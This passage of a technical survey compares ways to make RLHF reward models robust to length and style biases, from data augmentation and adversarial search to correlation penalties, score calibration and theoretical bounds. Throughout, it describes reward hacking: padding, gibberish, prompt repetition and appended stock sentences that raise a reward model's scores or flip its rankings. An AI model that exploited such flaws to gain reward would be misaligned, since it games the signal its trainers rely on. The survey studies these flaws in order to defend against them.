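The paper also states a proposition that training on the augmented data leaves no causal arrow from artefact to label. The proof concerns only the labels, so a trained network could fit all the new ones and still reward length. Every added pair contains at least one off-topic response, which a language model can easily recognise. The network could learn to give all off-topic responses the same low score, whatever their form, and keep a length bonus for on-topic ones. In the original pairs, where both responses are on topic,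 the longer one still wins about 60% of the time. The shorter policy outputs suggest that the network in this experiment learned this scoring rule only partly or not at all.

Some properties that don't depend on the prompt should also count, and Liu and colleagues give safety as an example. Under their rules, an unsafe response can win because it is on topic, or a safe borrowed response can tie with an unsafe one. They propose a safety filter for future work.

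### Editing one quality at a time

Borrowed responses teach a reward model to tell relevant text from irrelevant text, but they add no close comparisons between two relevant answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds those comparisons with a method called Crome. For each prompt, a large language model lists the attributes that should decide the quality of an answer, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, changing as little else as possible. Crome pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the version that is better on that attribute as the winner.

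Crome also makes ties by placing two answers under an unrelated question. Two of the paper's examples, in paraphrase, are:

| Kind of pair | Question | Response 1 | Response 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute edited | Show two potential causes of global warming in a table | Names emissions and land use, and explains how gases trap heat and dark surfaces absorb radiation | Names emissions and land use with less explanation | Response 1 wins |
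| Tie | How do RS232 and RS485, two standards for serial connections, differ for a programmer? | A detailed account of the themes of *The Chances*, a play by John Fletcher | A plainer account of the same themes that closes with a summary | Tie |

The more accurate answer about global warming is also longer, so this pair alone would teach the reward model to favour length. Two other kinds of pair counteract this. In one, the language model writes a more concise version of the same answer, which is preferred to the original. In the other, an edited answer and its original can appear together again under an unrelated question, where neither is preferred for its length.

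Wins use the Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie with reward margin $m$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at a margin of 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2 in either direction. As in RRM, a filter keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

Srivastava and colleagues trained three reward models (an ordinary one, RRM and Crome) on UltraFeedback, using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. They tested all three on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which transforms prompts and responses in 23 ways that should not change the ranking. They also picked out the RewardBench pairs whose correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the incorrect one.

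| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Correct answer shorter | Length-controlled win rate after DPO | Characters per response after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% | 63.5% | 52.4% | 3,572 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 67.7% | 56.2% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 87.8% | 73.1% | 83.2% | 59.9% | 3,445 |

RRM helped much less here than in its own paper. It gained only four points on the pairs with a shorter correct answer, and its policy wrote longer responses than the ordinary reward model's policy. We would expect this if the network had learned to detect off-topic text but kept most of its length bonus for on-topic text. However, the training data also differed, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation. RRM's safety score fell from 77.5% to 74.7%, consistent with the concern about its labelling rules, but in a second comparison with Bradley–Terry reward models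 it rose from 69.3% to 73.1%.

Part of Crome's 20-point gain on the pairs with a shorter correct answer may come from better safety judgments rather than reduced length bias. A refusal is usually shorter than the harmful answer it should beat, and Crome's safety score was almost ten points above the ordinary reward model's. The policy's responses also became only 4% shorter. In best-of-32 sampling, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's selection in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, with ties in the rest.

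Crome improved on 21 of the 23 transformations in reWordBench, two of them by about 50 points, but lost 31 points on the one that appends code to a response. This loss is not visible in the average, and it came on one of the transformations closest to padding.

Crome also depends on how well its editor model identifies what makes an answer good. With a weaker editor, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it scored 85.2% on RewardBench, still above RRM. When Srivastava and colleagues had the editor vary emoji, length, formatting, fluency and grammatical voice as if these were the qualities that mattered, accuracy fell significantly. The trained reward models beat their own editors on RewardBench by two to three points, so they do more than copy them. But if an editor wrongly treats a closing summary as a mark of completeness, Crome will teach the reward model to favour closing summaries.

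### Keeping the content and changing the length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) address only length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They sort responses into five length bands and use GPT-4o-mini to edit them in two ways. The first edit adds or removes filler and repetition to change a response's length without changing its meaning. The second makes the content worse but keeps the response in the same length band.

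Length edits serve first as a test. If a reward model prefers A to B, but reverses its choice once A has B's length, the original preference probably came from length. Kim and colleagues make several such edits for each pair and call the pair biased if more than half of them reverse the ranking. In the Moon example, the wrong answer beats the correct one only with its padding, so removing the padding flips the ranking. The method would then add two kinds of training pair:

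- **Same content, new length.** "Yes. The Moon's surface gives off a faint glow" loses to "No. The Moon reflects light from the Sun."
- **Same length, worse content.** "No. The Moon reflects light from the Sun" beats, for instance, "No. The Moon reflects light from nearby stars."

Kim and colleagues sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer and generated about 945,000 edited pairs from them. The test flagged 47% of the original pairs as biased, and those pairs yielded 412,286 training pairs.

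The weak point of Kim and colleagues' method is its labels. They discard the original preference labels and re-score the pairs with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. When a length edit reverses the model's choice, they treat the new choice as correct. This works in the Moon example, but if A was longer because it contained a necessary explanation, and the edit removed part of it, the worse response is labeled the winner. A classifier checks that each length edit preserves meaning, but it rejected under 1% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini's edits almost always preserve meaning or the check is lenient.

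The accuracy figures are another reason for doubt. The last column below covers only pairs where people preferred the shorter response, so a reward model that always picks the longer one would score zero. For comparison, the table includes ODIN, which separates length from quality through a term in the loss.

| Reward model | RewardBench average | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter response |
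|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| Baseline, fully retrained on edited pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Baseline, lightly retrained on edited pairs | 49.7% | 24.8% |

Random guessing would score about 50% in both columns. Training on the edited pairs removed the preference for longer responses, but in these tests the result is hard to distinguish from having no preference. On RewardBench's chat category, the baseline scored 71.8% and the fully retrained model scored 49.1%.

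Light retraining, which adjusts only small matrices added to the network, had no effect on the length bias. The list example suggests a reason. The responses in each new pair match in length, so training on them doesn't directly reduce a length bonus the network has already learned. Full retraining can change the features that produce the bonus.

The downstream results are much better than those accuracies suggest. PPO with the retrained reward model produced a policy whose responses were 45% shorter than those from the baseline's policy. The length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 model rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and the ordinary win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%. Brevity alone cannot explain these gains, because the ODIN policy wrote similarly short responses and won only 11.3%. The retrained reward model probably captures some useful information that the preference benchmarks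 don't measure.

### Training a policy to find failures

Borrowing and editing both start from responses that already exist. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for new responses that a reward model scores highly by mistake. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to recognise a mistake without asking a person. Let $r_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $r_2$ the score from the second one, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An adversarial policy learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

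$$r_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T(x),\\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the starting policy's average score on the prompt, and $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward. With $\lambda$ around 10, the best strategy is to write responses that the target reward model scores above $T(x)$ and the second reward model scores very low.

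1. Train the adversarial policy and collect its responses.
2. Keep those that pass the threshold and on which the gap $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ lies at least 1.96 standard deviations above its usual value.
3. Pair each with a good response from the starting policy, and mark the adversarial one as the loser.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
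5. Attack the new reward model in the same way.

Human judges confirmed that the attack had found a worse response with a higher score in 79% to 100% of cases against three leading reward models of the time. Over-optimization in ordinary training produced such responses in 18% to 24% of cases. Each model had a different weakness. Skywork's gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model did so for long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model did so for text without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked poorly or not at all on the others.

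After two rounds the attack stopped working. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.29% to 83.99%, but this is weak evidence of improvement because Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to keep. In downstream training, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Their best quality was only slightly higher in experiments with a gold reward model, so the method mainly delays reward hacking. The method takes 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another.

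Adv-RM has particular difficulty with length and template biases because most reward models share them. Suppose both reward models score a padded answer 1.5 standard deviations above average. With $\lambda = 10$, the adversary's reward for that answer is $1.5 - 15 = -13.5$. Its reward for a garbled response with scores of 0.5 and −3 is $0.5 + 30 = 30.5$, so the search moves towards garbled text rather than padding. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a failure if all the reward models make the same mistake. They do report that responses grew little in length when they trained policies on the repaired reward models. They also observed that overtrained policies often produced good responses with excessive formatting, which did not count as successful attacks because the quality was not clearly lower.

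### Letting the reward model guide the search

REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), avoids the second reward model. It builds responses that the reward model scores wrongly, one token at a time. To find a good response with a low score, REFORM takes the five most likely next tokens from a policy that already follows the preferences. It uses the reward model to score the text so far with each token added, then picks a token that lowers the score but is still fairly likely. To find a bad response with a high score, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. Widening the choice to ten tokens found more of these high-scoring failures but made the text less readable.

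The search covers only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which have the largest reward margins. Pathmanathan and Huang chose these pairs because earlier work had found them especially influential, and Singhal and colleagues' study of length also suggested that a small set of easy pairs shapes the whole reward model. If a new response reverses the ranking of its pair, the method adds it to the training data with the correct label and trains a new reward model from scratch. Nobody checks the label by hand, so the method assumes that the policy's response really is good or bad.

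| Dataset | Original pairs | Pairs with REFORM | Preference accuracy before | Preference accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

Each accuracy was measured on 512 test pairs and has a standard error of about two points, so neither drop is clear evidence of a loss. Training from scratch mattered more, since accuracy fell to 51.5% when Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone.

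The robustness tests used a language model to pad responses, capitalise or misspell harmful words, or repeat harmful phrases. On average, REFORM lost less accuracy than ordinary training, though it did slightly worse on capitalisation. In the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average improvement of 35% to 45%. The test, as they define it, alters the preferred response and counts how often it stops winning, so it measures whether a good answer still wins after padding, but not whether padding lets a poor answer beat a better one.

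Policies trained with the repaired reward model were about as harmless as before, or slightly more so, under best-of-16, PPO and DPO. Their text remained as readable, but DPO responses became slightly less varied.

### Changes outside the training pairs

No theorem connects the pairs these methods add to the responses a policy might write later. Training lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples, and a network can fit all of them and still fail on a new kind of padding. None of the five methods defines a set of changes and proves that a ranking survives every one of them, so none provides a certified radius. Crome does worse on appended code even though its average improves, which shows how unevenly the gains can carry over. When Adv-RM's attack fails after two rounds, the result applies only to the search, second reward model and starting policy used.

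Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim universal robustness, because no search can generate every possible failure in text. They suggest looking for guarantees in the reward model's internal feature space, where one region can represent many variants of a response. For padded text, such a guarantee would still need the missing bound on how far padding moves the features, and adding training pairs does not provide that bound.

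## Changing the loss or correcting the score, and the guarantees that come with it

The crudest way to remove a length bonus is to subtract it. In the Moon example, the reward model adds 0.6 for each unit of length. If a developer subtracts 0.6 per unit from every score, the correct answer gets 2.0, the padded wrong one gets 1.3, and the correct answer wins again. Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty of this kind. With a real network, nobody knows the size of the bonus in advance. The bonus per unit may also vary with length, and part of it may be justified if the extra words are useful. Later methods estimate the bonus from data and remove it either during training, through an extra term in the loss, or afterwards, by adjusting the model's scores.

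### Penalising correlation with length

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual baseline for methods that change the loss. An ordinary reward model has one linear head. ODIN puts two on the same network, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$), and trains their sum on the preference pairs. The core of its extra penalty is

$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length}),$$

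where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of responses, a measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The penalty is lowest when the length head tracks length and the quality head has no linear relation to it. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only $r_Q$. The second head matters because annotators do lean towards longer answers. With one head, the network could only reduce the correlation by fitting their labels less well. With two, the length head can absorb the lean.

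A score can depend nonlinearly on length even when its correlation with length is zero. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 words get bonuses of 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between length and bonus is zero, but a policy that writes 100 words can gain one point by padding to 200.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, address this with a method called FiMi-RM, which learns the shape of the curve before removing it:

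1. Train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up a length bias.
2. Train a small network that receives only the length of a response and outputs a predicted score $\hat r$. Its training maximises $|\rho(r,\hat r)|$.
3. Train the reward model further on the Bradley–Terry loss plus $|\rho(r,\hat r)|$, which this time it minimises. Alternate between the two networks every eight steps, so that the curve keeps up with whatever length preference remains.

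The correlation no longer depends on a linear relationship between length and score, because the small network can give $\hat r$ any shape. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per word would therefore be too small for short answers or too large for long ones.

The results below are for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The win rates are length-controlled and measured against the starting policy, with GPT-4 as judge.

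| Reward model | Accuracy, preferred response longer | Accuracy, preferred response shorter | Win rate, best-of-8 | Tokens, best-of-8 | Win rate, DPO | Tokens, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 | 62.2% | 174 |

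FiMi-RM narrows the gap between the two accuracy columns from 24 points to 8. With Gemma2-9B, the gap falls from 33 points to under 3, while ODIN leaves a gap of 20. In best-of-8 sampling, FiMi-RM beats ODIN by only 1.2 points on Qwen, which could easily be chance, but by 3.2 points on Gemma. These were short dialogue answers, so the fitted curve is of little use for predicting how a reward model scores answers of a thousand words.

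Methods that compute a correlation over a whole batch share another weakness, which comes from the Bradley–Terry loss. That loss compares responses only within a prompt, so the network can raise or lower all the scores for one prompt at no cost. Suppose a batch contains two prompts:

| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 |
| A | 200 | 1.5 |
| B | 300 | 0.0 |
| B | 400 | 1.0 |

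The correlation between length and score is exactly zero, yet the longer response scores a full point higher under both prompts. The network offsets its length bonus by giving lower scores to responses to the prompt with longer answers. Computing the correlation within each prompt, as Singhal and colleagues did, would reveal the bonus.

### Matching scores across lengths

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) go beyond requiring zero correlation between score and length. They start from counterfactual invariance, which means that a response would keep its score if its length changed and everything that length does not affect stayed the same. Checking this directly requires pairs of texts that differ only in length, which are hard to write. They therefore enforce the same distribution of scores for short and long responses, which invariance implies if their causal diagram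 is right.

Their method sorts responses into $M$ length bins and adds a penalty for every pair of bins:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes a family of smooth functions, finds the one whose average differs most between the two bins, and squares that difference. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. An MMD of zero therefore rules out the curved preference in the earlier example, as long as the bins are narrow enough to separate 100 words from 200.

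Equal distributions are necessary for invariance, as Wang and colleagues point out, but they do not guarantee it. If the short responses in the data are better than the long ones by one point on average, and the reward model gives long responses a one-point bonus, the two distributions can match perfectly even though padding a short response still raises its score by a point. Conversely, if long responses really are better in the data, an accurate reward model violates the condition and is penalized.

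An experiment with a stock opening shows how much this matters. Wang and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but sounds unsure. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response in 80% of pairs and in front of the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained policies with PPO, sampled 50 responses to each test prompt, and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase:

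| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 responses contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Penalty over all responses | 62.6% |
| Penalty within preferred and within rejected responses | 19.8% |

A simple example suggests why the last version does best. Suppose a reward model ignores the phrase and scores every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% are preferred, so they average 0.8, while those without it average 0.2. The penalty over all responses treats this gap as bias, although the model has none. To close the gap, the network must either subtract 0.6 points for the phrase or give less weight to content, and both conflict with the preference labels. A penalty that compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected only with rejected, is zero for this model. The same problem arises with length in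 any dataset where longer responses are preferred more often.

Separating the two groups isn't always better, though. When the trained policies were tested on judging the sentiment of film reviews, their average accuracy was about 74% after PPO with an ordinary reward model, 59% with the separated penalty and 88% with the penalty over all responses. For length, Wang and colleagues plot many PPO runs, in which both versions of the penalty did better against the starting policy than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Stronger penalties also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, so the coefficient controls how far the preference moves, and a developer can set it too high.

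### Several features in one loss

Each of these penalties deals with one feature at a time. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, combine several in a method called PRISM. They measure length and vocabulary variety by rule, and ask GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy and creativity from 0 to 10. With $\Phi_j$ for feature $j$ and $\Delta$ for the reward margin of the preferred response, the loss for a pair is

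$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r,\Phi_j)^2, \qquad K = \sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-(\Phi_j(y_c)-\Phi_j(y_r))^2/\omega_j^2}.$$

The last sum in the loss is a correlation penalty like ODIN's, with one term for each feature. The kernel $K$ measures how similar the two responses are in these features. It equals 1 when they match on all of them and approaches 0 when they differ widely. The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how large a difference counts as wide.

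Subtracting $\lambda_1 K$ raises the margin that the network needs on matched pairs, so those pairs have more influence on training. This is sensible, since a network cannot rank two equally long answers by length. But the effect is small, because Ye and colleagues keep $\lambda_1$ at or below 0.1, and a shift of 0.1 increases a pair's influence by at most 11%. As the list example showed, matched pairs also don't directly change a bonus the network has already learned. And because the weights $\alpha_j$ are learnable, training can shrink $K$ by moving weight to the features that differ most between responses. Any reduction in bias probably comes mainly from the correlation penalty.

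One of the GPT-4o ratings is helpfulness. Penalising a reward model because its scores correlate with helpfulness works against the model's purpose, unless the rating mostly reflects style.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model that used the same training data and a Llama-3 model of the same size. More than half the gain came from the reasoning category, where Liu and colleagues had suggested that spurious features matter least.

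RM-Bench is a more direct test, because in its hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. PRISM got 46.9% of these right, which is still worse than chance and close to the 46.6% scored by the best earlier model in the comparison. Overall, PRISM scored 71.0% and the earlier model 70.1%. The published figures for PRISM are slightly inconsistent, since its scores by subject average 73.1% and its scores by difficulty average 71.3%, while the two averages agree for the other models in the table. PRISM did poorly on the hard comparisons even though Ye and colleagues report correlations close to zero between its scores and length, tone and sycophancy on the same benchmark. An ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length.

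### Fixing the average score

Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization does not mention length at all. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add the square of the average score in the batch to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i}) + r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]\right)^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs. Their reasoning starts from the linear head. A score is the length of the head's weight vector, times the length of the feature vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. They found that the weight vector stays close to its initial length of 1 throughout training. The network therefore widens its margins by moving the feature vectors of preferred and rejected responses apart, and these differences grow larger and more uneven as training goes on. Hong and colleagues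 argue that this makes scores unreliable on unfamiliar text, and that their penalty restrains the outliers.

The penalty does something slightly different from what they describe. They give a gradient that grows with each response's own score. Differentiating the formula instead gives every response in the batch the same push, in proportion to the batch average. A pair with scores of 100 and −100 adds nothing to the penalty. Over many random batches, the expected penalty is

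$$\mu^2 + \frac{\text{variance of the pair averages}}{B},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average score and a pair average is the mean of the two scores in a pair. So the penalty discourages the network from scoring both responses to one prompt very high and both responses to another very low. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves exactly this freedom open, and the network in the two-prompt example used it to hide a length bonus. Adding the sum-to-zero term to a correlation penalty might therefore make such hiding harder, though that is a conjecture.

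The measured effect on style is clear, whatever the mechanism. The table shows RM-Bench accuracy for 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on Skywork data. In the easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
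| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

A smaller style bonus would produce this pattern, because a style bonus helps on the easy comparisons and hurts on the hard ones. The row for $\lambda = 0$ is Skywork's released model, so differences in training may explain part of the change from that row to the next, but they cannot explain the steady trend in the other three rows.

Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the reward model with $\lambda = 0.001$. They summarise the outcome on AlpacaEval as 40% shorter responses and a 7% higher win rate, but the two figures have different baselines:

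| Policy | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the sum-to-zero reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The 40% reduction compares the last row with the first; compared with the ordinary reward model, the reduction is 39%. The 7% gain is relative to the ordinary reward model, from 8.41% to 9.02%. That difference of 0.6 percentage points is too small to distinguish from chance on a benchmark of about 800 prompts. The useful finding is that responses became much shorter with no visible loss in win rate.

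Experiments with a gold reward model support the method more broadly. On UltraFeedback prompts, the sum-to-zero models agreed best with the gold model on new prompts, on responses from unfamiliar language models, and on both together. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model stopped improving in the second half of training, while those trained with the sum-to-zero model kept improving. However, the gold model was ArmoRM, which Zhang and colleagues found nearly always favours bold text, so the experiment could not have detected a policy that raised its score by adding bold text.

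### Correcting a finished reward model

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), estimates the length bonus from a reward model's own scores, which suits developers who have downloaded a model and don't want to retrain it. As Zhao and colleagues describe the method, it fits a straight line to score against length, using scored responses close in length to the one being corrected, and treats the fitted value as the part of the score due to length. Because each neighbourhood of lengths has its own line, the overall correction can follow a curve.

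Suppose responses of around 100 words score an average of 1.0 and responses of around 300 words score an average of 1.8. A 100-word answer with a score of 1.5 ranks below a 300-word answer with a score of 2.0. Subtracting the average for each length leaves the short answer with 0.5 and the long one with 0.2, so the short answer now ranks higher.

The method needs only a pool of scored responses, with no labels or training. Without labels, it can't separate a bonus for length from a bonus for content that is more common in long answers. If the 300-word answers in the pool really are better by 0.8, the correction reverses a correct ranking. The correction also depends on the pool, so the same two answers would get different corrections among terse responses than among wordy ones. A correction fitted to ordinary responses can fail on the extreme ones that best-of-N selects.

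*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) bases its correction on the network's internal features instead of a word count. It starts with pairs of responses that a reward model ranks correctly and alters them until the ranking flips. One method uses gradients to find the words that affect the score most, then has GPT-4o paraphrase the text at those words. The other appends a stock sentence to each response, warning that the better one may be harmful or misleading and calling the worse one helpful and safe.

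The researchers pass the activations of the network's twelfth layer through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Changes spread thinly over the original activations become concentrated in a few features. For a Llama-based reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, a small classifier distinguished paraphrased pairs from unchanged ones 94.6% of the time using the sparse features, compared with 50.9%, no better than guessing, using the original activations.

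With $z$ for the sparse features of a response, the more successful of two corrections adds a learned adjustment to the original score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + u \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(z) + b.$$

LayerNorm rescales the features to a standard mean and spread, and training sets only the weights $u$ and the constant $b$. The training objective pushes the better response in each altered pair to score at least a fixed margin above the other, and penalises the square of every adjustment on unaltered pairs to keep ordinary scores where they were.

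The ordinary reward model ranked every altered pair in the test wrongly, so it would score zero in the middle columns below. The last column gives the share of unaltered pairs that the corrected model still ranked correctly, first with the correction for stock sentences and then with the one for paraphrase. The data are Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

| Reward model | Restored after stock sentences | Restored after paraphrase | Unaltered pairs still correct |
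|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 81.3% | 20.5% | 96.1% / 93.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 95.2% | 33.3% | 93.9% / 93.5% |
| Beaver 7B | 100.0% | 65.3% | 86.8% / 85.2% |
| Deliberately poisoned 7B | 92.0% | 26.6% | 95.6% / 98.1% |

The learned adjustment undoes most of the effect of stock sentences, which leave a recognisable trace. It works less well on paraphrase, which spreads its effect over many words, and restores a third or fewer of the flipped rankings for three of the four models. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, it restored 52% to 82% of them. The other correction suppresses the features that alterations activate most. It needs no training, but it lowered the Qwen model's score on RewardBench 2 from 83% to below 60%, while the learned adjustment left that score almost unchanged.

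The stock-sentence test is relevant to templates but doesn't cover padding. Both responses receive an extra sentence, so their difference in length barely changes, and the two sentences contain opposite claims about quality. A reward model could resist these sentences and still favour whichever response has an extra paragraph. The correction is also trained on examples of the alteration it is meant to undo, so a developer must know roughly which alterations to expect.

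### What PRISM's bound covers

Of these methods, PRISM is the one whose paper proves a theorem about how well the reward model should do on new data. Let $\mathcal{E}(r)$ be the average loss of a reward function on new preference pairs, $N$ the number of training pairs and $m$ the number of features. The bound in Ye and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-3\delta$,

$$\mathcal{E}(r^*) \le \inf_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{E}(r) + \frac{4LC}{\sqrt N}\left(1+\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right) + \lambda_1 LC\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt m}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{|G|}}+\frac{2}{n}\right) + \lambda_2 LC\sqrt{\frac{m\log(N/\delta)}{N}}.$$

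Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of reward functions, $C$ limits their size, and $L$ (here 1) is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the margin. The values $|G|$ and $n$ describe how finely the theory approximates its kernel. The average loss should exceed the best achievable loss by at most the sum of three error terms. The term for limited data halves when the number of pairs quadruples. The term for approximating the kernel does not depend on the amount of data. The last term, for estimating correlations, shrinks with more pairs and grows with more features.

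With the experiment's values and $\lambda_1$ at its maximum of 0.1, the kernel term is the largest error term. The part of it that depends on $m$ is already $0.082\,C$, and collecting more pairs would not reduce that part. With about 796,000 pairs, six features and $\delta = 0.01$, the data term is $0.014\,C$ and the correlation term is $0.001\,C$. Scores in this class cannot exceed $C$ in absolute value. If $C$ is above about 7, the error terms alone add up to more than 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score.

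As printed, the inequality is also trivial. The proof defines $r^*$ as the reward function in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest average loss, so the left side equals the first term on the right, and the inequality always holds because the other terms on the right are positive. The proof's steps suggest a more useful inequality, with the trained reward model's loss on the left. It would show that this loss is close to the lowest achievable in $\mathcal{F}$.

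The choice of class is a deeper problem. Ye and colleagues motivate the theorem with a kernel whose value stays the same however much someone pads or restyles the two responses, and functions built from such a kernel would be unaffected by padding. But the kernel in the loss and the theorem compares responses by their length, vocabulary and rated tone, so every function built from it depends only on those features. If the correct Moon answer and the bare wrong one match on the measured features, every reward function in $\mathcal{F}$ gives them the same score. There is no reason to expect the 8-billion-parameter network in the experiments to belong to this class, since it takes the whole text as input.

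Even a repaired bound would not rule out length bias, because it assumes that new pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs. If longer responses win more often in both, a reward model with a length bonus has a lower average loss than one without, so it is better by the theorem's measure.

### An average, or one decision

RLHF-COV and DPO-COV, two algorithms named after corruption, over-optimization and verbosity, have a proven bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy, as measured by true reward minus a length penalty. The bound holds even if some of the preference labels are corrupted. It shrinks with more data as fast as the best earlier bounds for clean labels and no length penalty. Proofs of this kind usually assume that the model can represent the true reward and that the training data cover the sort of responses a good policy would write. The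 developer chooses the length penalty. If it is too high, the guarantee still holds, but the best policy by this measure writes answers that are too short.

Both bounds concern averages. A certified radius concerns one comparison or one update:

| Guarantee | What it limits | What it assumes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM's bound, read generously | Average loss on new pairs | New pairs resemble the training pairs; the reward model belongs to the kernel's class | Any particular ranking |
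| RLHF-COV and DPO-COV | Average shortfall of the policy | A model of the true reward and the label errors; a suitable charge for length | Any particular response |
| Sign-preservation radius | The sign of one response's advantage | A linear head, fixed features, and a head error smaller than the radius | The sign was wrong to begin with, or the text changes |
| Deletion certificate | The majority vote between two responses | No more than a stated number of added tokens | The vote was wrong to begin with, or the padding is longer |

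A reward model can have a low average loss and still fail badly on a rare kind of response. Suppose one style of padding appears in 1% of pairs and the reward model gets all of them badly wrong, with a loss of 3 on each. This adds only 0.03 to the average loss. But if 1% of a policy's responses use that padding and outscore all others, best-of-64 sampling will return a padded response for 47% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can then make the padding common, so that responses no longer come from the distribution that the bound covers.

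A certificate doesn't depend on how often a type of response occurs, so a shift in the responses the policy writes cannot invalidate it. However, a certificate alone doesn't show that the reward model's preference is correct. Checking that requires labelled pairs, which are used to measure certified accuracy. If a reward model had a certified accuracy of 60% on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, a standard inequality would imply, with 99% confidence, that its certified accuracy on all pairs from the same source is above 55%. That bound no longer applies once the policy starts writing different responses, although each certificate computed for a new response still holds for that response.

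## What robustness costs in accuracy on preference data

A spurious feature helps predict the labels, so removing it may reduce accuracy on held-out pairs from the same annotators, even if the reward model becomes a better guide for training. The size of the loss depends on how the reward model used the feature and which pairs are in the test set.

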